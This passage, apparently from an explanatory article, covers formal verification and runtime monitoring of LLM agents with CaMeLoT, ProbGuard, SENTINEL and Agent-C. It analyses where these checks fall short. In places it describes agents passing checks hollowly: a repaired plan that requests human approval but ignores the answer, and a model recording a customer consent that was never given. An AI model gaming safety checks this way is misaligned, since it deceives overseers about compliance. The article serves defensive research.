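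None of the tasks contained a prompt injection, so the experiment shows how often the two systems agree on ordinary requests, but not how many attacks either of them stops. It also shows a drawback of the policies, since both systems blocked 17 plans for requests that nobody had tampered with.

The second experiment tested requirements about whole runs. The researchers wrote seven rules for the security operations centre, a plan that satisfies all of them, and seven unsafe variants of the plan, one for each rule. CaMeLoT caught all seven variants. A simplified version of CaMeL that tracks only tainted data caught one variant, in which the agent blocks an internet address that came from the reader.

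The researchers designed each variant to violate a particular formula, so any correct model checker must catch it, and they chose rules they expected CaMeL to miss. The result confirms that the translation from Python to nuXmv works on these plans, but it gives little information about how many of the unsafe plans agents produce in practice would violate one of the seven rules.

A smaller test used plans that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote itself. In one request, the user mentions a colleague's suspicion about a computer, says that time is short and tells the agent to skip the approval. CaMeLoT rejected all four bad plans listed in the paper, while the simplified CaMeL rejected none. Although four plans is a very small sample, this is better evidence that the rules can catch mistakes a language model makes under pressure from a user.

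The experiments don't measure two of the claimed advantages. The paper argues that an early check saves the time and tokens of running a plan that would fail anyway, which is plausible, but it gives no figures for the savings. It also doesn't report how often the planner successfully repairs a plan after a counterexample.

### What a proof about calls leaves open

Of the 64 plans that both systems allowed in the AgentDojo experiment, 42 worked and 22, about a third, did not. The policies concerned security, so they were right to allow even the plans that failed, since a plan can handle every piece of data correctly while doing the wrong task. The researchers expect stronger planning models to reduce the number of failures.

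Even a formula that names the desired action proves less than its English description suggests. The third rule for the security operations centre has the description "isolation must occur":

```
AF call_isolate_host
```

A proof of this formula shows that every path through the plan contains the call. It doesn't show that the call works, because CaMeLoT has no information about what tools do or whether they can fail. It also doesn't show that the plan isolates the right computer, because the proposition doesn't include the computer's name.

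It also doesn't show that isolation is the right response. One of the four bad plans treated the alert as a false alarm and never isolated anything. The paper counts the rejection as a success, which may be fair if the plan merely assumed that the alarm was false. But the rule would also reject a plan that investigates the alert and isolates the computer only if the threat is real, because one branch of that plan never isolates it. Only plans that isolate the computer regardless of the evidence can pass. The paper's own safe plan checks the sender's reputation and scans the attachments, then isolates the computer without using either result. In an organisation with many false alarms, this rule would disconnect many healthy computers.

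The rule on human approval has a similar gap:

```
AG ((call_isolate_host ∨ call_block_ip ∨ call_disable_account) ⇒ request_ir_approval_called)
```

The proposition on the right becomes true when the plan requests approval, not when somebody grants it. In the safe plan, the line that requests approval comes directly before the line that isolates the computer, and the plan never checks the answer. If the approval tool halts the program when the team refuses, the plan is safe. If the tool only returns "no", the agent isolates the computer against the team's decision, and the formula is still true. The developer has to find out which of these happens, because the model doesn't include how the tool handles a refusal.

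Other rules have similar gaps. The rule that every ticket must be resolved or escalated doesn't distinguish one ticket from another. A plan that opens two tickets and then resolves only the second satisfies it, because a call to resolve comes after both openings. The rule against isolating a computer immediately after scanning attachments uses AX, which covers only the next state. An assignment has its own state, so a line such as `x = 1` between the two calls should be enough to satisfy the rule.

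The repair loop makes these gaps more important. When a plan fails, the planner receives the violated rule and has to write a plan that passes. The easiest repair may be to add an approval request whose answer the plan ignores, or an isolation step that the evidence doesn't justify. A language model could do this without bad intentions, because it may not be able to infer the rule's purpose from what the check requires. Before relying on the loop, a developer could write the simplest plan that satisfies each formula and see whether it is acceptable.

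Loops cause errors in the other direction. Suppose a plan isolates every computer on a list:

```
for host in infected_hosts:
    isolate_host(host)
```

CaMeLoT's model allows the program to leave the loop before the first round, so AF call_isolate_host is false, even if the list always contains at least one computer. The model may also allow the loop to repeat forever, although Python would stop at the end of the list. In that case, AF is false for any call that comes only after the loop, unless a fairness constraint excludes the endless path. The paper doesn't describe such a constraint. The researchers accept these false alarms in exchange for a small, finite model that includes every order of steps the plan could follow.

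### When language models write the formulas

Security policies don't cover what a particular user wants, so CaMeLoT can also derive formulas from the user's request. A language model only fills in a form, such as "enables", with the transaction check as the trigger and the password change as the target. Ordinary code then checks that the tools exist and writes the CTL formula from a template.

The researchers tested this on all 97 AgentDojo tasks, again with Claude Haiku 4.5. For 85 tasks, the required actions that the model extracted exactly matched the state-changing actions in the known solution. Counting actions that the model correctly marked as conditional raises the number to 88. For the other nine, CaMeLoT would have checked the plan against the wrong list of actions. The score also measures only whether the model identified the necessary actions, not whether it chose the right template,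 so confusing "must happen" with "must remain possible" wouldn't necessarily lower it.

A separate test did cover the templates. The researchers designed 20 cases, each to fit one of the formula types, so the cases are simpler than most real requests. In every case, the extracted formula was equivalent to one they had written by hand. All 20 correct plans passed and all 20 incorrect ones failed.

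To test whether the forms were necessary, the researchers also had four models write CTL directly, with the same list of permitted names. nuXmv then checked whether each formula was well formed and used only names from the list.

| Method | Tasks with no invalid formula, out of 97 | Valid formulas |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano writes CTL | 12 | 182 of 655 |
| GPT-4.1 mini writes CTL | 79 | 574 of 612 |
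| Claude Haiku 4.5 writes CTL | 96 | 493 of 494 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes CTL | 94 | 551 of 554 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 fills in forms | 97 | 182 of 182 |

Most of the weakest model's errors were invented names. The two Claude models made almost no errors of either kind, and since all four models date from 2025, newer ones may make even fewer. The forms therefore prevent few invalid formulas when the model is strong.

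Invalid formulas are also less dangerous than valid formulas with the wrong meaning, because nuXmv reports the invalid ones but returns an ordinary verdict for the others. If a model writes AF for the password request, CaMeLoT rejects every correct plan. If the model writes EF where the user wanted an action in all cases, CaMeLoT accepts plans that may skip the action. The table doesn't measure these mistakes.

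Other work suggests that such errors are common. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on specifying, checking and enforcing the safety of language-model agents, reports that language models write well-formed LTL more than 90 per cent of the time. But in one study of translation from English, only 44.4 per cent of the translations were correct when the system worked alone, and 86.11 per cent when a person could clarify the ambiguous parts. In a formal language for planning problems, GPT-4o produced valid descriptions in 96.1 per cent of cases and correct ones in 24.8 per cent. The tests differ too much for a direct comparison with CaMeLoT, and GPT-4o is an old model, but the gap between valid and correct is still a good reason for a person to read each formula before anyone relies on a proof of it.

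### Whether plans need CTL at all

CTL is unusual in this field. Of the 38 studies that Dantas and colleagues reviewed, 13 use some form of temporal logic, most commonly LTL. These counts are approximate, because a single reviewer selected the studies and a later check found that 11 suitable ones were missing. The survey gives AgentVerify as an example of CTL in one place and of LTL in another. *AgentVerify* (Fang, 2026), a single-author preprint that has not been peer reviewed, uses LTL as its specification language and mentions a more expressive branching logic only as a possible improvement.

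AgentVerify offers 23 LTL templates for an agent's memory, tools and interactions with people. One forbids deceptive answers to a user's question, so someone must again decide which answers to label "deceptive". AgentVerify's most successful component analyses a complete record of what the agent did, rather than checking its plan in advance. On 15 artificial scenarios, its accuracy was 86.67 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for simple conditions on individual actions. *AgentVerify* reports that the difference wasn't statistically significant, so the benchmark gives little evidence that temporal logic improved the result.

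LTL suits such records because each record is a single path. With only one path, "on all paths" and "on some path" mean the same thing, so CTL's distinction between them has no effect. This is also true of the message plan and the safe plan for the security operations centre, since neither plan branches.

The researchers behind CaMeLoT say that a linear logic would have been enough for the examples in their paper. This is right for the seven security rules, which contain no E. AF call_isolate_host becomes F call_isolate_host, for instance, and the rule on tickets becomes G (create ⇒ F (resolve ∨ escalate)). But 6 of the 20 cases in the test of extracted formulas use templates with EF, and so does the password example:

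```
AG (call_get_most_recent_transactions ⇒ EF call_update_password)
```

No LTL formula is equivalent to this one, for the same reason as with AG EF ¬harm. The correct plan has two branches after the transaction check:

```
Check ── Update ── Done
Check ── Done
```

The formula is true of this plan but becomes false if the planner deletes the branch with the update. By contrast, an LTL formula that is true of a plan stays true whichever branches the planner deletes.

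An LTL checker could still have handled the password plan indirectly. The developer would use it to try to prove that no password change ever follows the transaction check, and would accept the plan if the proof failed. This works because the plan checks the transactions in only one place. Suppose another plan checks them in two places, and a password change can follow the first check but not the second. The proof would fail because of the first check, so the developer would accept the plan, even though the second check makes the CTL formula false. The researchers' remark is therefore true of this example only if one allows the indirect method, and it isn't true of the template in general.

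Even when the EF formula is right, it is a weak test of the user's request. CaMeLoT omits the "if" condition, so a plan that changes the password only when nothing is suspicious also passes. A plan whose condition can never be met passes too, because formulas with E are unreliable on simplified models. To require the change whenever something is suspicious, the developer would need a model that labels the result of the investigation. The developer could then write AG (suspicious ⇒ AF call_update_password), which contains no E and has an LTL equivalent.

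Of all CaMeLoT's templates, this one comes closest to the requirement that repair stay possible. Suppose the security agent also had a tool called release_host, which reconnects an isolated computer. The developer could then require that isolation never be final:

```
AG (call_isolate_host ⇒ EF call_release_host)
```

The paper's safe plan would fail the check because it ends with the computer still isolated. An engineer might reconnect it the next morning, but the model stops at the plan's last line and includes neither the engineer nor the network. The developer could satisfy the formula by adding an optional call to release_host at the end, but this wouldn't make the plan safer if the network needs an engineer to restore it. To check whether the isolation is reversible, the developer would have to model what can happen after the plan finishes, which the program's text doesn't describe.

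## Checking agents whose behaviour is random or only sampled

CaMeLoT can check every path through a plan because the language model has already finished writing it. If an agent chooses its actions one at a time, the model being checked has to include everything the language model might output next, so it rules out very little behaviour.

A language model computes a probability for every token (a short piece of text) that could come next, and a program then draws one at random. In principle none of these probabilities is zero, so a call that deletes a customer's files is nearly always possible, even if it would happen only once in a billion runs. CTL ignores how unlikely a branch is, so AG ¬delete is false. Many developers discard the least likely tokens or always take the most likely one, which makes some calls impossible after a particular text. But which calls are impossible depends on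 everything the agent has read, and nobody can test every email and web page it might read.

A developer can put a program between the language model and its tools to block certain calls. AG ¬delete can then be true whatever the language model outputs. If no such program can prevent the harm, the developer has to give up the "on all paths" requirement and ask how likely the harm is.

### Replacing "all paths" with a probability

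Probabilistic CTL (PCTL) is a version of CTL for asking that question. Its formulas describe a Markov chain, a transition system with a probability on each step. The probabilities of the steps out of a state add up to 1 and depend only on that state, not on how the system got there. PCTL replaces A and E with an operator P that has a probability bound.

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| P≥0.95 [F able] | The learner becomes able with a probability of at least 95 per cent |
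| P≤0.01 [F harm] | Harm ever occurs with a probability of at most 1 per cent |
| P≥0.9 [F≤20 able] | The learner becomes able within 20 steps with a probability of at least 90 per cent |
| P=? [G ¬harm] | A query: how likely is it that harm never occurs? |

Suppose that in the tutoring model the agent gives a hint or an answer with probability 0.5 each, and that a hint makes the learner able with probability 0.8 and confuses the learner with probability 0.2. Let x(s) be the probability of ever reaching Able from state s. Then:

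```
x(Start)    = 0.5 · x(Hint) + 0.5 · x(Answer)
x(Hint)     = 0.8 + 0.2 · x(Confused)
x(Answer)   = x(Start)
x(Confused) = x(Start)
```

Substituting the last three equations into the first gives x(Start) = 0.4 + 0.6 · x(Start), so x(Start) = 1. The learner therefore becomes able with probability 1. AF able is still false because some paths never reach Able, although together those paths have probability 0. Each time the learner is at Start, it has a 0.6 chance of returning there without becoming able, so the chance of this happening 20 times in a row is 0.6²⁰, or about 1 in 27,000.

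Requiring probability 1 is therefore weaker than requiring "on all paths" for AF, but not for AG. If any path reaches harm, it does so after finitely many steps, and the product of those steps' probabilities is greater than zero. So P≥1 [G ¬harm] is true only when AG ¬harm is true. A developer who finds AG ¬harm too strict has to choose a nonzero probability of harm to accept.

In the Quit variant, suppose a confused learner gives up for good with probability 0.1 and returns to Start with probability 0.9. A hint then leads to Able with probability 0.8, to Quit with probability 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, and back to Start with probability 0.18. Returning to Start only postpones the outcome, so the probability of ending in Quit is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.8), or about 2.4 per cent. The tutor's choice at Start doesn't change this figure. A tutor that gave a hint only once in a hundred exercises would take longer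 to lose learners, but would eventually lose just as many.

The tutor would satisfy a limit of 5 per cent on lasting harm. Yet if 100,000 learners use it, about 2,440 will give up permanently. To reduce the expected number to one, the chance that a confused learner quits would have to fall from 10 per cent to about 0.004 per cent. The average also doesn't show how the risk is distributed among learners. An overall rate of 2.4 per cent could mean that every learner has the same risk, or that a tenth of them have a risk of 24 per cent and the others have none.

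These results depend on the probabilities staying the same from one hint to the next. If the chance of success started at 0.8 but halved after each failed hint, and nobody quit, about 8 per cent of learners would never become able, however many hints they got.

### A Markov chain learned from past runs

The probabilities in the tutoring example are invented. For a real agent, *PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) estimates them by counting what the agent did in earlier runs. Its monitor, ProbGuard, then watches the agent at work and intervenes when the estimated probability of staying safe falls too low.

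One of their examples is a household robot that turns on the stove and then leaves the kitchen to do something else. The requirement is that it never stays away too long while the stove is on:

```
AG ¬(stove_on ∧ ¬in_kitchen ∧ away_too_long)
```

ProbGuard handles such a requirement in four steps:

1. People choose the yes-or-no facts that matter, here the three in the formula. Each combination of them that can occur becomes a state.
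2. The agent performs the task repeatedly, and a program counts the steps between states. In the stove example, 31 of 184 steps from "stove off, robot in the kitchen" led to the stove being on, which gives a probability of about 17 per cent.
3. PRISM, a model checker for probabilistic systems, computes P=? [G ¬unsafe] for the states of this chain.
4. While the agent runs, the monitor compares the value for the current state with a threshold θ. If the value is lower, the monitor stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

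The developer writes AG ¬unsafe, but the third step replaces "on all paths" with the probability of a safe path. The paths are those of the learned chain, which may lack steps that the real agent can take. To allow for steps that never occurred in the recorded runs, ProbGuard adds one to the count of every step that people consider possible. If a state has four possible next states and the runs left it 184 times, an unseen step gets a probability of 1/188, or about 0.5 per cent. This is more cautious than zero, but the figure comes from the added count, not from evidence about the agent.

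If every state of the chain can lead to an unsafe state, however small the probability, the system will eventually reach one with probability 1, so the estimated probability of staying safe is zero from every state. The estimate is informative only if some runs end safely or the query has a time limit, which ProbGuard also supports.

Wang and colleagues tested the monitor on simulated household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. They learned each task's chain from 30 runs.

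| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop the agent, θ = 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop the agent, θ = 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop the agent, θ = 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop the agent, θ = 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Add a warning to the prompt, θ = 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

With the strictest stopping rule, few runs were unsafe, but at least 87 per cent ended with neither an unsafe event nor a finished task. The agent failed to finish most of the tasks it would otherwise have completed safely. Warnings preserved far more of the agent's usefulness and still prevented about two thirds of the unsafe runs. But the learned chain describes the agent without warnings, so its probabilities may no longer apply once a warning has changed what the agent does, and ProbGuard doesn't update them during use.

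A second test used Apollo, a self-driving system that contains no language model, in a simulator. Some of the rules had deadlines, such as stopping within ten seconds of meeting a yellow light. For this rule, ProbGuard adds a counter to the chain. The counter starts at the yellow light, and the chain enters a violation state if the counter runs out, so the requirement becomes AG ¬violation. In all seven scenarios, the monitor warned before the violation. At θ = 0.3 it raised no false alarms in separate safe runs, and its warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead. The shortest would be useless, since one check takes about 0.1 seconds. At θ = 0.7 the longest warning grew to 38.66 seconds, but the monitor also raised an alarm in every safe scenario.

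Thirty runs are too few for a statistical guarantee, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. To be 95 per cent confident that an estimate is within ten percentage points of the truth, they would need between 185 and 1,016 runs for driving, and between 530 and 100,000 for the household tasks. The lowest figure is what a standard bound gives for a single probability with error ε and a permitted failure rate δ:

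```
n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) = ln(40) / 0.02 ≈ 184.4
```

An error of ten points is also far too large for many requirements, because a tutor that drives away 2.4 per cent of its learners would be indistinguishable from one that drives away nobody. Reducing the error to one point takes a hundred times as many runs, about 18,445. The driving figures also assume that a step nobody observed has probability zero, because the method that adds one to each count would have required an impractical number of runs. More runs can't correct a chain whose states omit something important, such as how often a learner has already failed.

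### A tree of sampled runs

ProbGuard generalises from recorded runs to a chain with many more paths. *SENTINEL* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) checks only the runs themselves, for agents that control a robot in a simulated home. It first tests whether a language model can translate safety rules into linear temporal logic and whether the model's plans satisfy those rules. It uses CTL at a later stage, when the simulator carries out the agent's actions.

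In that stage, the agent attempts each task five times from the same starting point. SENTINEL merges the runs into a tree, where runs that begin the same way share a path until the agent acts differently. It then checks formulas such as "a lit candle is never within half a metre of anything flammable" on this tree. Zhan and colleagues chose not to build a complete model because a realistic home has too many states and they know of no tractable probabilistic model of a language model's outputs. They describe the method as detecting violations, not as providing a guarantee.

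"On all paths" here means on all five runs. The tree under-approximates the agent's behaviour, because it contains only what occurred in those runs and omits nearly everything else the agent might do. If AG ¬harm is false on the tree, the agent did cause harm in the simulator, but if it is true, the next run may still be harmful. In the tutoring model with the probabilities above, 20 per cent of learners become confused at some point, so there is a 33 per cent chance (0.8⁵) that none of five learners does. AG ¬harm would then hold on the tree even though it is false of the tutor.

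For AG EF ¬harm, neither a pass nor a fail is reliable, because the tree may end just before a repair or omit a state from which no repair is possible. AF is also difficult to check, because on a finite tree it can only mean "before the run ends".

SENTINEL's safety checks use only the quantifier A. For the kinds of rules that Zhan and colleagues list, checking the tree gives the same result as checking each run separately in linear temporal logic. Checking the tree is faster, though, because the checker examines a beginning shared by several runs only once. With 100 runs, it took 0.82 seconds instead of 18.

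The runs revealed hazards that a plan doesn't show. In one, the agent picked up a wine bottle and then opened an overhead cabinet. These steps look harmless in a plan, but the bottle and the cabinet door collided. In another, the program that steers the robot took the shortest route to a shelf and carried a burning candle past a towel. GPT-5 attempted 20 candle tasks five times each, and none of the 100 runs was both successful and safe. Zhan and colleagues tried simply putting out the candle whenever something flammable came into view, but this failed in most of these tasks, often because the flammable object was outside the camera's view or the run broke a different rule.

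GPT-5.5, the best of the models tested, reached the goal without breaking a rule in 51.7 per cent of its runs across all 211 scenes. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 11.1 per cent. Detecting violations is still useful when they are this common, because even a few runs will usually contain some.

The counterexamples also helped an agent improve. With up to three rounds of feedback from SENTINEL, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 increased its share of safe runs by 10.8 per cent. The increase was 5.2 per cent when a second copy of the language model judged the runs instead, and that judge missed nearly 83 per cent of the unsafe runs. But the comparison somewhat favours SENTINEL, because the final score used the same formulas that had produced its feedback.

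### How much a clean sample proves

As agents improve, a test will more often contain no violation at all, and the developer then has to decide what that is worth. Suppose each run violates the requirement with the same unknown probability p, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no violation in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is only 5 per cent:

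```
(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05,   so   p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n
```

| Runs without a violation | 95% upper bound on p | Violations in 100,000 runs at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 45,000 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 9,500 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1 |

If an agent's true failure rate were above about 1 per cent, it would have less than a 5 per cent chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. The true rate may be much lower, but 300 clean runs are not enough to establish that. An agent that fails once in a thousand runs has a 74 per cent chance of passing all 300.

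The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent, which they often aren't. Five attempts at each of 60 tasks make 300 runs, but they reveal less about an unfamiliar task than 300 different tasks would. If the language model always takes the most likely token, repeating a task in the same simulated situation may reproduce the same run. If a developer finds a violation, changes the agent and tests it again, the calculation can't include runs from before the change.

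Even with independent runs, the bound covers only conditions like those in the test. Zhan and colleagues decline to estimate probabilities because an agent's behaviour varies with the prompt, the sampling settings and the version of the model behind the provider's interface. A tutor tested for 300 lessons with motivated adults may do much worse with tired children. Completing 300 one-hour lessons without a failure also doesn't show what happens after a year of use. People who want the agent to fail change the conditions most, because they choose their requests instead of drawing them at random.

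### Blocking forbidden calls while the model writes

An outside filter avoids this problem for some requirements, because it blocks a forbidden call however likely the agent is to attempt it. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes such a filter, Agent-C, which checks each tool call as the language model writes it.

Agent-C's main example is a customer-service agent that must identify a customer before opening an order. In CTL, a developer could write this as AG (open_order ⇒ identified). Agent-C instead uses rules made of patterns such as "before" and "after", which it translates into first-order logic, where formulas can compare values. The rule can therefore require that the identified customer own this particular order, a comparison that CaMeLoT's propositions can't make.

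When the language model has written a complete call, Agent-C adds it to the record of earlier calls and uses the solver Z3 to check whether the record can still be continued in a way that satisfies every rule. If it can, the call goes ahead; otherwise Agent-C discards the call and has the model try again. It can go back to the start of the call and continue from there if the model is open-weight, with accessible token probabilities, but has to send the whole prompt again if the model is commercial. After too many failures, it records an error instead of making the call. Agent-C also discards a call if Z3 gives no answer within two minutes, so that an undecided call can't break a rule.

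"All paths" here means every run that passes the filter. As with a sandbox, the developer doesn't have to predict which calls the language model will propose, because the filter removes the steps that would break the rule. The proof requires no probabilities or sampled runs, and it holds for hostile customers as well as ordinary ones.

However, Agent-C handles "before" rules better than "after" rules. Suppose a rule requires an agent to close every file it opens. Once a file is open, a later call could always close it, so the filter has nothing to block. The filter can block bad calls, but it can't make the language model close the file. If the agent tries to finish while a file is still open, Agent-C marks the run as having ended in error. The theorem that whole runs comply covers only runs without this mark. For the requirement AG (open ⇒ AF close), Agent-C therefore detects failures at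 the end of a run but doesn't prevent them.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a set of 115 retail and 50 airline tasks in which another language model plays the customer. In the table, a "useful" run is one that completed the task without breaking a rule.

| Agent and tasks | Runs within the rules, without → with Agent-C | Useful runs, without → with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% → 100% | 76.5% → 80.5% |
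| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% → 100% | 42.0% → 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% → 100% | 71.0% → 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% → 100% | 38.0% → 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7% → 100% | 25.5% → 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% → 100% | 17.3% → 35.8% |

The 100 per cent was to be expected, because the test measured compliance with rules that the filter enforces. It is good evidence that the program works as designed, but it would have been the same if the rules had omitted something important. The increase in useful runs is more informative, especially for the weaker model, though part of the increase comes from the definition, which excludes runs that break a rule. Even with Agent-C, more than half of the airline tasks failed. With Qwen3-32B, tasks also took 44 per cent longer than without a filter.

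The researchers also wrote 17 retail and 17 airline scenarios in which a customer tries to get something the rules forbid, such as a refund to a different account. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the rules in only 4 of the 17 retail scenarios and carried out the harmful task in 5. A developer who had tested it only on ordinary retail tasks would have expected it to comply 93 per cent of the time. With Agent-C, no agent carried out a harmful task in any of the 34 scenarios. The researchers had listed the harmful actions by hand, so this result also tests the rules to some extent. If the scenarios are treated as a random sample, 34 scenarios without harm still leave an upper bound of about 8 per cent on the rate of harm that the rules fail to cover.

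The guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the information the filter receives. Kamath and colleagues assume that no other process changes the tools' data while the agent is running. If an order's owner could change between the check and the call, a permitted call might open somebody else's order. For rules that require the customer's confirmation, the researchers added a tool that only records that the customer has agreed. If the language model can call this tool at any time, it can record an agreement that the customer never gave, and the filter will permit the next call. It would be safer to have the customer press a button that the language model can't operate.

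Agent-C checks tool calls but not the text the agent writes to the user. For the tutor, a developer could make "answer" and "hint" separate tools and block a third answer in a row, and this rule would hold in every run. But the filter would still permit a confusing hint, because it cannot detect in advance how a hint will affect a learner. The 2.4 per cent of learners who give up would still give up, and developers would have to observe learners to find out whether the real figure is higher or lower.
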